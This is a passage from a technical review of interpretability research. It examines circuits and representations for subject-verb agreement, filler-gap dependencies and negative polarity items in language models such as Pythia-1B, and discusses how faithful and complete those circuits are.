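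These results weaken the case for SAEs in this task. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train anything, and a neuron circuit has no error components. SAE features could still be worth training if they are easier to understand, as the human ratings suggest. However, the neurons in that survey were the mixed output numbers, so the ratings are weak evidence about the activations that Arora and colleagues used.

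For each structure, Arora and colleagues used 300 minimal pairs to find the circuit and only 40 to evaluate it, all generated from the same template. They also ran the search comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value on the other sentence in the pair. In principle, this version can also find neurons that behave the same way for singular and plural subjects. Activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

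### What keeps running during the test

The test ablates only components of the kind under study, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to produce agreement on their own. Arora and colleagues don't explicitly say how they treat the attention heads when they evaluate a neuron circuit, but their formulas imply that they leave them intact. If so, every head still gathers information from earlier words while the neurons outside the circuit are fixed at their averages.

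This changes what the percentage measures, because the baseline, m(∅), is then the logit difference of a model in which all MLP neurons are fixed at their average activations but attention still works. The embeddings of "key" and "keys" already differ, so attention could pass some information about whether the noun is singular or plural to "cabinet" without using any MLP neurons. If this produced a logit difference of 1 out of the full model's 4, a circuit would reach 100% faithfulness by recovering the other 3, even though it would not explain the 1 produced without neurons.

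The circuit also doesn't show how the subject's number reaches the verb. Attention carries this information, and one head may carry much of it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that agreement in Gemma 2B depends mainly on one attention head in both English and Spanish. The head adds a signal for the subject's number to the residual stream at the final position, and a small set of neurons in the last MLP layers responds to this signal. A circuit limited to neurons could include these neurons and score close to 100% without including the head.

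Replacing activations with averages can also leave intact the parts of the network that identify the subject. In these templates the subject is in the same position in every sentence, and the researchers calculate a separate average for each position. A neuron that marks the second word as the subject has roughly the same activation in every test sentence, so replacing that activation with its average hardly changes it. The neuron still marks the subject, even though it has formally been ablated. The same applies to the feature circuits in Pythia-70M. A perfect score on such a test shows that the circuit conveys whether the subject is singular or plural, given a network that already treats the right word as the subject.

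Setting activations to zero would switch off a neuron like this. Arora and colleagues repeated the search with zeros instead of counterparts, and neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits of the options they compared. This supports their choice of unit but doesn't show which neurons identify the subject.

The feature circuits and neuron circuits cover different parts of their models, so we can't conclude from their sizes that Llama 3.1 8B needs about twice as many components for agreement as Pythia-70M. The feature circuits include attention outputs and the residual stream as well as MLP outputs, but leave the early layers intact without counting them. The neuron circuits cover the MLPs in every layer, but leave attention intact without counting it. Comparing neurons with SAE features of MLP outputs within Llama 3.1 8B is fairer, because both leave the same components intact.

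### From a list of neurons to a wiring diagram

A list of 200 neurons doesn't specify which neurons affect which others. To test the connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each neuron directly influences each later one. They kept the strongest connections, ablated the rest and measured faithfulness as before.

Recovering over 80% of the logit difference took about 100,000 connections, an average of at least 100 outgoing connections per neuron. This is between a tenth and a fifth of the possible connections, depending on which of the paper's two totals one uses. In the same experiment, RelP found more faithful circuits across the range of sizes than a version of integrated gradients for connections that Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024.

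So the set of important neurons is small, but their interactions are dense. A diagram with 200 boxes might fit on a large sheet of paper, but one with 100,000 arrows would be unreadable. A much smaller set of connections may be enough, and current methods might miss it because they rank connections one at a time, just as they rank neurons.

Even a complete set of these connections would omit part of the mechanism. Any connection from a neuron at "keys" to a neuron at "cabinet" has to pass through attention, but the diagram doesn't show which head it uses. RelP also holds the attention weights fixed when it estimates a connection's strength, so it can measure how much information flows from "keys" once a head attends to that word, but not how much each neuron contributes to making the head attend there.

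### More coverage, less understanding

The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand recovers a fifth of the behaviour, and the circuits that recover nearly all of it are harder to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They partly interpreted a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", using automatically generated descriptions of the neurons and the text on which each one activates most strongly. The overall arrangement made sense. Neurons in the middle layers respond to the number of the noun at "secretaries" and at the preposition after it, and neurons in the last layers respond to the number of the verb at "cars". But they interpreted only five neurons in detail, and even these don't have simple roles. One responds to singular nouns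 and pronouns such as "it" when its activation is positive, and to various Russian nouns and pronouns when its activation is negative.

The automatic descriptions are an unreliable substitute for this work. Arora and colleagues concluded from the examples that the neuron with the highest score at "secretaries" responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they", when its activation is negative. The part of its description printed in the paper refers to "direct references to objects or concepts" and doesn't mention number. The description of the next neuron, which responds to plural nouns in several languages, does mention a plural suffix. Someone who relied on the descriptions alone would understand the second neuron's role but miss the first's, and this would not affect the circuit's faithfulness.

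*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* tries to keep circuits readable in a larger model by placing SAEs at only a few points and training a mask to select which features to keep, instead of ranking them one by one. Agreement is among its test tasks. The paper also describes a more demanding test of whether a circuit is understood, in which its account of the algorithms found was used to design inputs on which the full model fails in predictable ways.

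## What does the most detailed account of agreement leave unexplained?

None of the automatically found circuits was both faithful and easy to read. Yao and colleagues came closer with a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, which they built partly by hand. They describe what each part does, and they tested the circuit in enough ways to show fairly precisely what their account leaves unexplained.

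### From the noun to the verb

The test sentences, such as "The guards near the doctor", combine 16 nouns for people with six prepositions. The model completes each one with is or are, was or were, or has or have. Yao and colleagues used 400 minimal pairs to find the circuit and a separate 192 to test it. Their numbering of layers and heads starts at 0, so L13 H7 is head 7 in layer 13, and the last layer is L15.

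The circuit has three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, spread over layers 1 to 12, detect that "guards" is plural.
2. L13 H7 carries this information to "doctor", where the model predicts the verb.
3. Eight neurons at "doctor", in layers 14 and 15, raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

To check the first stage, Yao and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns, each preceded by "The". One neuron in layer 5 averages 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. The other nine follow the same pattern. These neurons therefore represent a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal, and they respond to "guard" much as they respond to a verb or an adjective.

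In the second stage, the head carries grammatical number along a single direction, found with DAS. This direction has slightly higher necessity than the whole head, and also slightly higher sufficiency (71% against 68%).

Three of the eight neurons in the last stage favour the correct verb. One has an average activation of 2.9 after plural subjects and close to zero after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have" while suppressing the singular forms. The other two are active after singular subjects and favour singular verbs. So the model first represents a singular subject by the absence of a signal, but by layer 14 it does so with active neurons. This would happen if the two neurons were active by default and the plural signal switched them off.

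### Five neurons that oppose the correct verb

The remaining five neurons work against agreement. Four are active after plural subjects and lower the scores of plural verbs, and the fifth does the equivalent for singular subjects. Averaging out any one of them increases the model's preference for the correct verb by 2.7% to 7.0%.

Training may produce such neurons because a language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and a component that hurts on one narrow test may help elsewhere. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small, of a type that earlier work had shown to lower the score of the correct answer on narrow datasets. It found that the head mostly lowers the scores of words that the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text, which improves the model's predictions overall. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron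 in Pythia-410M that pulls predictions towards the general frequency of each word. This makes the model less confident, which worsens its predictions whenever it was right.

The opposing agreement neurons might likewise prevent overconfidence. Replacing their activations with average values on ordinary text would show whether the model's predictions get worse without them, but Yao and colleagues report no such experiment. We therefore know how these five neurons affect the verb, but not why the model has them. Components that work against the correct verb form aren't unique to Pythia. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head in Gemma 2B that does the same.

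A search that keeps only components with a positive effect on the correct answer will miss all of these.

### What people chose

Yao and colleagues looked for one head and a set of neurons because of two observations about the fully trained model. L13 H7 carries most of the number information, and attention contributes almost nothing to processing the subject at its own position. Averaging out that contribution lowers the agreement gap only from 3.48 to 3.43.

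They took candidate neurons from a RelP ranking. They had also found with DAS that the direction representing number changes from layer to layer as the MLPs add to it, so they added a few neurons whose output pointed along the next layer's direction. This gave 21 candidates. Three times, they dropped the neuron whose removal made the least difference and tested the circuit again, which left 18.

They acknowledge that they made several judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist. The choice of neurons seems fairly safe, though, because all 18 are in the top 35 of two automatic rankings, by RelP and by integrated gradients. The choice of scope matters more. They allowed the circuit to draw only on L13 H7, the MLPs in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 at the position before the verb. That scope covers one attention head and about 115,000 neurons,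 and it excludes some components they knew to be involved.

| Part of the model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13 H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| The circuit: L13 H7 and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The whole scope: L13 H7 and about 115,000 neurons | 83% | 88% |

The circuit has about 94% of the effect of its scope on both measures, with roughly one in 6,000 of the neurons. If the scope is the target, then, the account is nearly complete. But even the whole scope falls short of the model's behaviour. (A pass mark of 80% would accept the circuit on sufficiency and reject it on necessity.)

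### What lies outside the scope

A second attention head, L15 H2, carries the subject's number to the final position but is outside the circuit. Its necessity and sufficiency are both at least 14%, and no other head outside the circuit reaches 7% on both.

Some neurons at the preposition are involved too. In the RelP ranking, the strongest neuron at "near" has more than half the estimated effect of the strongest neuron at the subject. "Near" has no grammatical number of its own, so an earlier attention head must have copied the number of "guards" to that position. The circuit includes neither that head nor the neurons at "near". L13 H7 collects the number information from both the subject and the preposition. When Yao and colleagues patched only what L13 H7 takes from one position, the subject had about twice the effect of the preposition (0.38 against 0.18).

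They also excluded the first MLP layer, L0, which they suspect builds the representation of number. Averaging it out at the subject made the correct verb about 2.3 times less probable, whereas averaging out layer 5 made almost no difference.

This is thin evidence for their suggestion. The experiment measured the probability of the correct verb among all possible words, not the relative probability of "is" and "are". Without L0, the later layers may have lacked information about which noun was in the sentence, which would make every continuation harder to predict. The embeddings of "guard" and "guards" also differ before any MLP has run, and one of the circuit's plural detectors is in layer 1. L0 could be creating the number signal, cleaning up one that the embeddings contain, or doing something more general that all later layers need.

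### Why the shares don't add up

Necessity and sufficiency measure the effect of interfering with a component, and two components can share the same effect. The 14% for L15 H2 may therefore overlap with the scope's 83%, so adding them doesn't show that only 3% is missing.

Components on the same path are the clearest case. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, about 31 neurons at the subject are enough to reach 50% on both measures, and attention head L13 H7 reaches 67%. These add up to 117% because the neurons act largely through the head, so interfering with either disrupts much of the same signal.

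The same problem affects L15 H2. It collects the subject's number mainly from the subject position, where the circuit's ten plural detectors contribute to it. Averaging out those detectors probably weakens the signal that L15 H2 carries. If so, the 83% already includes part of that head's 14%.

Yao and colleagues patch the entire output of L13 H7, including whatever it collected from the preposition. The circuit's score therefore includes some of the number information that travelled through "near", even though the circuit omits the preposition neurons that helped bring it there. Treating the 83% score as the share of the mechanism that researchers have described overestimates that share.

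To check whether they had missed anything within the scope, Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of the other 115,000 neurons with those from randomly chosen sentences. The agreement gap was 3.68 when the random sentence had a subject of the same number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, a difference of 0.14. Patching the circuit moves the gap by 5.77. So the other neurons have very little influence on the verb as long as the circuit is working normally.

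They seem to matter somewhat more when it isn't. Patching the whole scope moved the gap 0.35 further than patching the circuit alone, while the choice of number in the random sentences made a difference of only 0.14. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different replacement sentences, but the result is what we would expect if some of the other neurons carried a weak copy of the signal. The experiment left L15 H2, the preposition neurons and L0 untouched, so it didn't measure how much they contribute.

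### Other sentences

Yao and colleagues tested whether their circuit works beyond examples like "The guard near the doctors" by trying it on three other sentence structures and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the agreement gap for the original sentence in each pair, with no intervention.

| Sentence type | Example | Agreement gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
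|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening words | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit explains agreement least well in the easiest sentences. When Yao and colleagues replace its outputs with their averages, the model still gives the correct verb more than eight times the probability of the incorrect one in sentences like "The guard". They attribute this to these sentences' different structure. The subject is also the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, and the last layers can use it without an attention head having to move it there.

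The 80 Wikipedia sentences come from real text, but they all begin with "The" and the subject noun, usually followed by a prepositional phrase, as in "The budget of the film". They are good evidence that the circuit handles new vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it handles new structures. In the two relative clause templates, the intervening noun is always singular. They don't include sentences such as "The guard that liked the doctors", in which a plural noun could lead the model to predict a plural verb.

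Sufficiency also stayed between 81% and 88% when Yao and colleagues added adjectives, put a phrase such as "At the office" before the subject, or used new nouns and verbs. They could also patch the circuit's activations from one structure into another. Activations from relative clauses, for example, shifted the verb after a prepositional phrase with 95% to 97% sufficiency. The signal evidently has much the same form in all of these sentences. The exception was activations from "The guard" alone, which reached only 53% to 59% sufficiency in the longer structures.

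The serious failure occurs when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The circuit's sufficiency drops to 42% on such sentences. Patching the circuit normally reverses the model's choice, but here it only reduces the odds in favour of the correct verb from about 40:1 to about 1.8:1.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions made after a noun phrase. The noun phrase doesn't have to end in a noun, because the circuit still reaches 80% on object relative clauses such as "The guard that the doctor liked", which end in a verb. That whole string is still a noun phrase, unlike "The guard near the doctors often". If they are right, the model uses other neurons to choose the verb when another word comes between the subject phrase and the verb. They propose keeping the earlier parts of the circuit and searching for these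 neurons at the adverb, which nobody has yet done.

### The circuit changes while the behaviour stays the same

The 18-neuron circuit describes one model at the end of its 143,000 training steps. Yao and colleagues also examined versions that the model's developers had saved earlier in training.

Pythia-1B learns agreement within the first 2,000 training steps. It then depends mainly on two heads in the last layer, L15 H7 and L15 H2, while L13 H7 plays almost no part. By step 18,000, L13 H7 has become the most important head, and by the end of training L15 H7 scores only 4%. Many of the same neurons remain important throughout, but their effect on the verb comes to depend on L13 H7 instead of L15 H7. L13 H7 also starts to use the number information at the preposition, which had no measurable role at step 2,000.

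The number of neurons falls over the same period. Yao and colleagues counted how many of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, the count was 555 at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end of training. The agreement gap rose only slightly, so someone looking only at the model's answers would have noticed hardly any of this.

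The outcome also depends on chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training texts. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the smaller Pythia models with nine new seeds each. Yao and colleagues used these models to compare ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed. In the table, a head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

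| Model | Subject neurons needed, step 2,000 | Subject neurons needed, end | Leading head's score, step 2,000 | Leading head's score, end | Same leading head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 12 | 70% | 65% | Yes |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 6 | 90% | 81% | Yes |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 48 | 49% | 34% | No |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 30 | 56% | 53% | No |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 255 | 94% | 71% | No |
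| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 29 | 80% | 88% | Yes |
| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 8 | 42% | 56% | No |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 14 | 69% | 51% | Yes |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 14 | 85% | 49% | No |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 58 | 59% | 32% | No |
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 31 | 49% | 67% | No |

All ten versions learned agreement early and had a similar median gap at step 2,000 (3.35) and at the end of training (3.39), but they ended up quite different internally. One needs 6 neurons at the subject, while another needs 255. The leading head scores 88% in one version and 32% in another, so an account built around a single head would work well for the first but leave out most of the mechanism in the second.

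The number of neurons fell in every version, but in eight of the ten, the leading attention head scored lower at the end of training than at step 2,000. Pythia-1B is unusual in this respect, because one of its heads became increasingly dominant. The new training runs stop at 410 million parameters, so Yao and colleagues could not use a second Pythia-1B to check whether its simple design was partly luck.

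Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers because their prediction error suddenly jumped during training. The number of neurons they needed for agreement rose sharply at the same points. Seed 3 continued to handle agreement well and came to need few neurons again, but none of the 12 it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement, relearned it late in training and needed 255 neurons at the end.

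Whether the explanation changed depends on how specific it is. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models of several sizes. It concludes that the algorithm tends to stay the same while different heads take over its steps, although the detailed evidence comes from the name-completion task. For agreement, the description "a few late heads carry the subject's number to the verb" holds for every version in the table. The more specific claim that L13 H7 carries the subject's number was false of Pythia-1B for the first part of its training, and anyone relying on it would have to check it again after any further training.

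### How does the model pick the subject?

In "The guard near the doctors", "doctors" comes immediately before the verb, so its number is already available at the final position and no head has to move it there. The plural detectors were tested on nouns that follow "The", and "doctors" also follows "the", so they may respond to both nouns. The circuit doesn't explain why L13 H7 still collects the number of "guard", or how the last eight neurons distinguish it from the number of "doctors".

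Findings from other models give reason to doubt that the answer lies in where the head attends. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report that the main agreement head in Gemma 2B, coincidentally also called L13 H7, attends broadly to the whole context, while a less important head focuses on the subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. They forced all four to attend only to "window" in sentences such as "The woman by the window is", which could continue with "amused", describing the woman, or "dusty", describing the window.

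If these heads determined the subject, the model should then have favoured "dusty". But the average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun and 0 as if the window were. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also exist elsewhere in the network. Their test shows that a model can keep track of the subject even when the heads that seem to point to it are attending elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the Pythia-1B circuit, because the test concerns the meaning of the next word in one small model, not the number of the verb.

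### The model's own mistakes

Yao and colleagues did not test whether their circuit explains Pythia-1B's errors on sentences with an intervening noun of the opposite number. The necessity and sufficiency scores are averages over all 192 test pairs, so the 10 or so pairs the model gets wrong have little effect on them.

The errors would be informative because a circuit that carries only the subject's number should favour the correct verb every time. Either L13 H7 sometimes carries the wrong noun's number, which would mean that the circuit's central component is misdescribed, or something outside the circuit overrides it, which would mean that an influential component is missing.

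Because a singular noun produces no signal in the plural detectors, a plural noun should interfere with a singular subject more than a singular noun interferes with a plural one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found an asymmetry of this kind in Pythia-70M. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but a separate pathway that carries the number of "lawyers" is mildly active and promotes a plural verb. Its effect is weaker when the first noun is singular. Removing this pathway eliminated much of the interference, so researchers can trace at least some agreement errors to a particular mechanism.

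The influence of the intervening noun also changed during training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* followed the choice between "is" and "are" through the training of several Pythia models, which at first favoured "is" regardless of the subject. Between about steps 128 and 512, they became much better at plural subjects followed by another plural noun, but not at plural subjects followed by a singular one, and they became worse at singular subjects followed by a plural noun. A nearby noun therefore had a strong effect on the verb for a while. The effect later weakened without disappearing, and in Pythia-1B errors became more common again between step 2,000 and the end of training, an increase that Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious".

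Circuits often fail this kind of test when researchers do run it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits on inputs where the full model gives the wrong answer. The hand-built circuits, and most of those found automatically, preserved much of the model's correct behaviour but accounted poorly for its mistakes. For agreement, one could start with pairs such as "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors", where only the intervening noun changes, and check which components pass that noun's number on to the verb. Yao and colleagues' pairs change only the subject, so their method could not find those components.

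## How much of the handling of filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items has been traced?

Yao and colleagues report that their circuit for agreement accounts for roughly four fifths of the model's preference. The studies of filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items discussed below give no such figure. They report causal effects, meaning how much the model's output changes when researchers replace a particular activation, and don't test whether the parts they found can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. We can convert some of their results into percentages, but only of something narrower than the whole behaviour.

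### Why these are harder to trace than agreement

The same filler-gap dependency appears in sentences that look different. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the filler is a question word. In "Actually, the kid the guest hated", it is an ordinary noun phrase at the front of the sentence, and in "It was the man that the boss scared", it is part of a construction called a cleft. Each sentence has a gap after the verb. A model could handle all of them with one mechanism or learn a separate one for each, and we can't find out which by studying a single construction. The same question applies to the words that permit negative polarity items such as "any", which can follow "no", "if", "only" or a superlative such as "fastest".

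No word marks the missing object in "The man knows who the teacher liked", so researchers infer that the model expects a gap if it predicts a full stop rather than a pronoun such as "her". This is a rougher measure than comparing "is" with "are", because the full stop and the pronoun each stand in for a large group of continuations. The sentence could also continue with "yesterday", and "The man knows that the teacher liked" could continue with "music" or "the" instead of "her".

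To get this choice right, a model has to detect the filler, keep that information available until the verb, and detect that "liked" needs an object. The usual minimal pairs change only the filler, so they can show how information about the filler moves through the model, but not how the model detects that an object is missing. Searches for agreement circuits similarly miss the components that identify the subject.

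### Finding the filler's signal with DAS

Most of this work uses DAS, the trained method introduced earlier. For example, we could use it on "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked" to test whether the residual stream at "liked", after a certain layer of Pythia-1B, contains information about the filler.

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the activation from each. Call them s (for "who") and b (for "that"). Each is a list of 2,048 numbers.
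2. Choose a random direction, a, which is also a list of 2,048 numbers, scaled to have length 1. Multiplying a by an activation, number by number, and adding up the products gives the activation's value along that direction, written s·a or b·a.
3. Run the model on the "that" sentence again, but replace b with b + (s·a − b·a)a. If the value is 3 for "who" and −2 for "that", this adds 5 times a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.
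4. Measure how probable the model now considers a full stop, which is the continuation that fits "who". Adjust a slightly to make it more probable, without changing the model's own weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many other pairs, patching in both directions, and test the final a on new pairs.

Researchers then train a separate direction for every other layer and word position. They report the log-odds score introduced earlier, where 6 means the patch changes the odds by a factor of about 400.

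A high score means changing the activation along this direction can make the model behave as if it had seen the other filler. The score doesn't show which heads or neurons put the signal there. The rest of the model also keeps running during the test, as it does when Yao and colleagues measure sufficiency.

### One direction with more effect than the whole activation

This line of research began with CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that Arora and colleagues used to test Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Six of its 29 tasks concern filler-gap dependencies and four concern negative polarity items. The researchers compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction. Averaged over all tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74. The next best method scored 3.66. It was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the two kinds of sentence by their activations.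 Taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence scored 3.17.

DAS has an advantage over these methods because its training uses the model's output. To see how much this matters, Arora and colleagues also trained DAS to make the model produce arbitrary words, "dog" for one half of each pair and "give" for the other. When they subtracted the score on this meaningless task from the score on the real one, DAS fell to 3.34, below the probe's 4.24. Much of its lead therefore came from its ability to steer the output even where the model has no relevant mechanism to find.

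Arora and colleagues also replaced the entire activation instead of its value along one direction, so the two interventions can be compared. The table gives their scores for Pythia-1B, taking the best word position in each layer and averaging over layers. The percentages show each score as a share of the score for replacing the entire activation.

| Input and the two continuations | Model's accuracy | DAS direction | Difference between averages | Entire activation |
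|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard/guards behind the managers (is/are) | 94% | 5.81 (118%) | 3.86 (79%) | 4.91 |
| I know that/what the uncle grabbed (him/full stop) | 76% | 10.69 (289%) | 3.63 (98%) | 3.70 |
| The same, with four more clauses before the gap | 54% | 5.79 (1,016%) | 0.59 (104%) | 0.57 |
| The/No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown (some/any) | 97% | 10.51 (238%) | 4.33 (98%) | 4.41 |
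| The/No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has (never/ever) | 99% | 14.09 (201%) | 7.09 (101%) | 7.00 |

DAS scores for these tasks don't show what share of the behaviour one direction accounts for, since they can be two or ten times the score for the entire activation. They can be this high because moving along a trained direction can also change parts of the activation that were the same in both sentences. The third row is the clearest example. Pythia-1B barely does better than guessing on these long sentences, so there is little behaviour to explain, yet the DAS score is 5.79, about the same as for agreement.

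The difference between averages gives a more believable share. For both "No" and "what", this one direction has about 98% of the effect of replacing the entire activation, so the signal seems to be very simple. The test sentences may exaggerate this simplicity, because the filler-gap pairs in the table always contrast "that" with "what", so the activations differ in much the same way from pair to pair, whereas the agreement pairs use many different nouns. The percentage also describes the signal at only one position at a time. It doesn't measure how much of the model's preference passes through that position or identify the components responsible.

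### A relay that develops in stages

The highest-scoring positions suggest that the model passes the signal along the sentence in several steps. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the effect of "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and in the later layers to "landed", where the model predicts "any".

Arora and colleagues followed this relay through the training of Pythia-1B. After 1,000 steps, the effect appeared only at "No" and "landed", the start and end of the route. The auxiliary "has" became important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. The filler-gap mechanism took longer to develop. By step 2,000 it involved the filler, the next word and the last word before the gap, but it included the main verb only after step 10,000. In both cases the model first learned a direct route and later added intermediate positions.

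Distributed alignment search (DAS) alone would be weak evidence for this account, since it finds some effect even in an untrained model. The linear probe mostly picked out the same positions, which makes the account more credible. But the scores at different positions don't measure how much each position contributes, because they all carry the same signal.

### Do seven constructions share one signal?

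Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to test whether a model represents fillers in the same way across seven constructions: two kinds of embedded question, main-clause questions, relative clauses, clefts, pseudo-clefts (such as "Who the man liked was") and topicalization (such as "Actually, the boy the man liked"). They trained each direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

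They also tested the directions on two controls, subject-verb agreement and a contrast between verbs that need an object, such as "liked", and verbs that don't, such as "ran". In the second control, the model had to choose between a full stop and a pronoun in sentences without a filler. The directions had significantly larger effects on the unseen constructions than on either control. This makes it unlikely that the directions merely encode "predict a full stop", and suggests that the model's representation of fillers is partly shared across constructions.

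The main results are presented as charts, but we can use the regression coefficients for the 1.4-billion-parameter model to estimate how much of the effect transfers. In the table below, 100% is the effect on constructions from the training set when the filler has the same animacy as in the training examples ("who" for people, "what" for things).

| Position of the patch | New construction, same animacy | Familiar construction, different animacy | New construction, different animacy |
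|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 49% | 29% | 13% |
| "the" | 62% | 64% | 46% |
| Noun | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Verb | 94% | 61% | 59% |

Only about half of the effect transfers at the filler, where "who" and "the boy" are different words. Nearly all of it transfers by the verb, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. We would expect this if the model started from different representations and converted them into a common signal for predicting a gap.

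The effect of animacy is more surprising, because standard accounts of English filler-gap constructions don't treat "who" and "what" differently in this respect. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to the finding in human psychology that sentences influence each other more if they share words. The large drop at the verb may also have a simpler explanation. When the animacy changes, the alternative to the full stop usually changes from "him" to "it", and the verb from one like "liked" to one like "built". A direction trained to make "him" less probable could have less effect on "it" even if the model represented both fillers identically.

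All these percentages compare the effect of one trained direction in different settings, so a direction could transfer perfectly and still carry only a small part of what the model uses to predict the gap.

### Common and rare constructions

Boguraev and colleagues then trained directions on one construction at a time to see which constructions gave directions that transferred best. They expected models to develop mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rarer ones. In 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main-clause questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations.

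Directions from other constructions tended to work better on the rare ones, and there was a weaker tendency for directions from common constructions to transfer well. But directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly, and directions from other constructions worked poorly on topicalization even though it is rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to separate the influence of frequency from that of grammatical similarity.

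Transfer was also weaker between short and long dependencies. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions trained on single clauses work up to "nurse", lose most of their effect at "said" and gradually regain it by "liked". The words up to "nurse" don't show that the gap is in a second clause, so the model presumably processes both kinds of sentence alike until then. It is unclear what happens to the signal between "said" and "liked". The model could store it in a different form there, or at other positions.

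### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

The Pythia models are trained on far more text than any person encounters. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, ran similar tests on a model with the GPT-2 small design, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. The table shows the average score at the best layer after the model had been trained on the whole dataset.

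| | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Direction trained on questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Direction trained on topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

On questions, a direction trained on topicalization has 74% of the effect of one trained on questions. In the reverse case, the figure is 63%. So even a small model develops a signal that the two constructions partly share. Desai and Nair had expected better transfer from questions, the more common construction, but found the opposite, which is further reason to doubt a simple rule based on frequency. They also tracked the model through nine more passes over the same text. In the main text of their paper, they report that the asymmetry disappears, but in a figure caption they write that it persists.

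The best scores were about 0.8 after one million tokens and 3 after 10 million, and they exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs much more text than children, who show signs of understanding these dependencies at around 18 months. The rise from 3 to 10 is ambiguous evidence about completeness, because they don't report how strongly the model itself preferred the correct continuation at each stage.

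### Three attention heads in Pythia-1B

These experiments don't identify the components that carry the signal. Kumon and Yanaka identified such components by patching attention heads and MLP stages directly, which requires no training. They studied three Pythia models (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (1 and 12 billion), using seven filler-gap constructions with a more varied vocabulary than in the earlier studies. As a control, they used factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", where the model also has to connect a word with an earlier one.

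In Pythia-1B, three of the 128 heads stood out in all seven constructions: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer, then head, counting from 0). The control sentences produced a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka infer that MLP stages in the early layers process the filler, the three heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP stages use it to predict the next word. The same heads stood out in a test on 20 real sentences containing embedded questions.

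The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also reuse a few heads across constructions, though not the same ones. Models with more layers process the dependency earlier. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which have the same number of layers but activations of different sizes, showed similar patterns.

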